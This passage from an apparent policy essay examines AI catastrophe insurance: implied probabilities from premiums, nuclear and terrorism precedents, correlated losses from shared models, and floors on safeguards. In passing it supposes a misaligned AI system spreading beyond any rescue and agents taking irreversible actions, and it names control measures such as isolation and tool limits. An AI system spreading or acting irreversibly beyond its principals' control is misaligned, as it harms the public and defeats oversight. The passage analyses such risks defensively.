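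His conversations with insurers suggest that a few would offer catastrophe cover of up to several hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of about 6–10% of the maximum payout, compared with typically 0.05–0.5% for ordinary cyber insurance. He expects that nobody would sell cover much above $500 million without government intervention.

A premium implies a probability. Insurers usually aim to pay out 40–60% of their premiums in claims and keep the rest for expenses, profit and the cost of capital. If every claim used up the whole policy, then

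Implied annual probability = premium × share paid in claims / maximum payout

For a premium of 8% and a share of 50%, the implied probability of a loss is 4% a year. This is a high estimate because insurers charge extra when they can't estimate a risk, which works like a margin of conservatism. The 4% also refers to losses of hundreds of millions of dollars, which are far more likely than the deaths of a tenth of humanity.

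The best evidence that insurers can price rare disasters comes from nuclear power. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected one serious accident (damage to a reactor's core) in about 400 reactor-years, while the latest official report at the time had estimated one in 20,000. For 100 reactors, those rates imply one accident every four years and one every 200 years, respectively. According to Trout, a 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer. This supports scepticism about low official estimates, but it doesn't show that a fixed minimum would have worked. The insurers' figure was an estimate, not a floor, and a regulator who had chosen a floor of one in 10,000 per reactor-year would still have been far too optimistic. The evidence also concerns only how often accidents happen, because policy limits protected the insurers from the largest losses.

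Insurers have done much worse with dangers they hadn't considered. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, commercial policies in the United States typically covered terrorism at no extra cost, which amounts to assigning it a probability of zero. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19, while insurers that covered business interruptions took heavy losses from lockdowns they hadn't foreseen. A minimum premium for terrorism would have helped before 2001, but someone would first have had to think of terrorism as a separate risk. Only a surcharge on every policy could cover a danger that nobody has identified.

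Nuclear insurance comes close to having a minimum premium. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, charges each site a base premium and can add a surcharge after inspecting it. If AI insurers did something similar, a minimum premium of 1% on a $2 billion policy would be $20 million a year, and developers that looked riskier would pay more. If half of premiums went to claims, that minimum would imply at least a 0.5% chance of a claim each year.

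A minimum is more useful when insurers compete. Trout expects that if a law required only modest cover and accepted any insurer, insurers would underprice the risk to win customers. He would accept only insurers with a strong financial rating, and would exclude "pure captives", which are insurers that a developer owns and that cover only that developer. A developer with a captive in effect prices its own risk, like a bank that uses its own risk model. Rating and capital requirements make it harder to sell cover at a price too low to pay for the losses, although they do not set a minimum estimate.

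Capital also matters because AI losses may come all at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with what insurers publicly claim to cover, and identifies dependence on a few underlying models as the clearest new problem. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a payout of $1 million and a 1% annual chance of a claim. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, they exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If every customer uses the same model and all the claims come from one fault in it, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in one year out of 100. Premiums of $20 million, twice the expected claims, would still leave it $980 million short in that year. A price floor can't solve this problem, so the insurer needs capital that reflects the shared risk, or a limit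 on how many customers depend on one model.

### When money cannot repair the harm

The most serious objection to all these financial schemes is that nobody can pay compensation for an extinct species or restore a dead population. Nagaraj and Lee go further and argue that capital has no counterpart for AI agents. In their model, a firm can reduce harm by preventing an action, detecting it or reversing it. They prove that if the action is irreversible and review can't stop it in time, only prevention keeps the risk acceptable. The second condition matters because review can still stop an action that a person must approve before it takes effect, though such approval is arguably a form of prevention. Mehta makes the related point that a central bank can lend to banks in a crisis after their buffers have failed, but no institution could provide a similar rescue after a misaligned system had spread.

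One reply is that a reserve or premium can prevent harm even if the money could never repair a catastrophe, because a developer that can save money by making its model safer has a reason to do so. This works only if the cost is proportional to the harm. Suppose a system has a 0.1% annual chance of killing 80 million people, 1% of the world's population. Valuing each life at only $1 million, the expected harm is $80 billion a year. Trout suggests compulsory cover of $2 billion or more. At a premium of 8%, the smallest such policy would cost the developer $160 million a year, or 0.2% of the expected harm. Using a floor to raise the estimated probability tenfold wouldn't help much, because the insurer would still lose at most $2 billion.

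A floor could work as it does in bank regulation but require safeguards instead of capital. In Mehta's system, a high score leads to isolation from networks, limits on the tools a model can use, slower deployment and more independent audits, all of which prevent harm. With a floor on reach, even a model in a sealed environment would need some of these measures. A regulator could also require a minimum set of safeguards for every model above a certain capability, without estimating any probability. That would avoid arguments over whether the risk is 0.01% or 1%, but it would treat some safe models too strictly.

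Mehta also acknowledges that ratios and buffers could seem rigorous even without the measurements that make them work in banking, so a developer that meets a numerical requirement might appear safer than it is. He proposes testing the system on simulated incidents before relying on it.

### Keeping a reward for safer design

As in banking, a uniform floor gives developers no credit for reducing a risk that is already below the minimum. For an event that would cause $200 billion of damage, cutting the annual risk from 0.05% to 0.01% lowers the expected harm by $80 million a year, but under a floor of 0.1% the regulator would treat the risk as 0.1% both before and after the cut.

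Tiers have a similar weakness. A developer with $10 billion of revenue could cut its reserve from $2 billion to $1 billion by moving a model from the third tier of the reserve scheme to the second. This gives developers a strong incentive to improve a model near the boundary, but improving a model far from it may earn them nothing if the tier doesn't change. Insurance may have the same problem. Trout concedes that insurers may find it hard to judge each AI company's technical risk, and may set premiums mainly by the size of its operations and the industries it serves. Such premiums discourage developers from deploying models too widely but give them little reward for making each model safer.

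Regulators and insurers can preserve part of the incentive in other ways. They can put the floor only on the factor that nobody can measure well, usually the probability, and let developers benefit fully from limits on access and potential damage. They can also make safe practices a condition of approval or cover. Cyber insurers already refuse some customers who don't use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and AI insurers could require defences against hidden instructions in the text a model reads. These conditions give developers an incentive even when the premium is at its minimum. But they cover only the practices that the insurer or regulator has listed, so a developer that invents a better safeguard needs another way to get credit for it.
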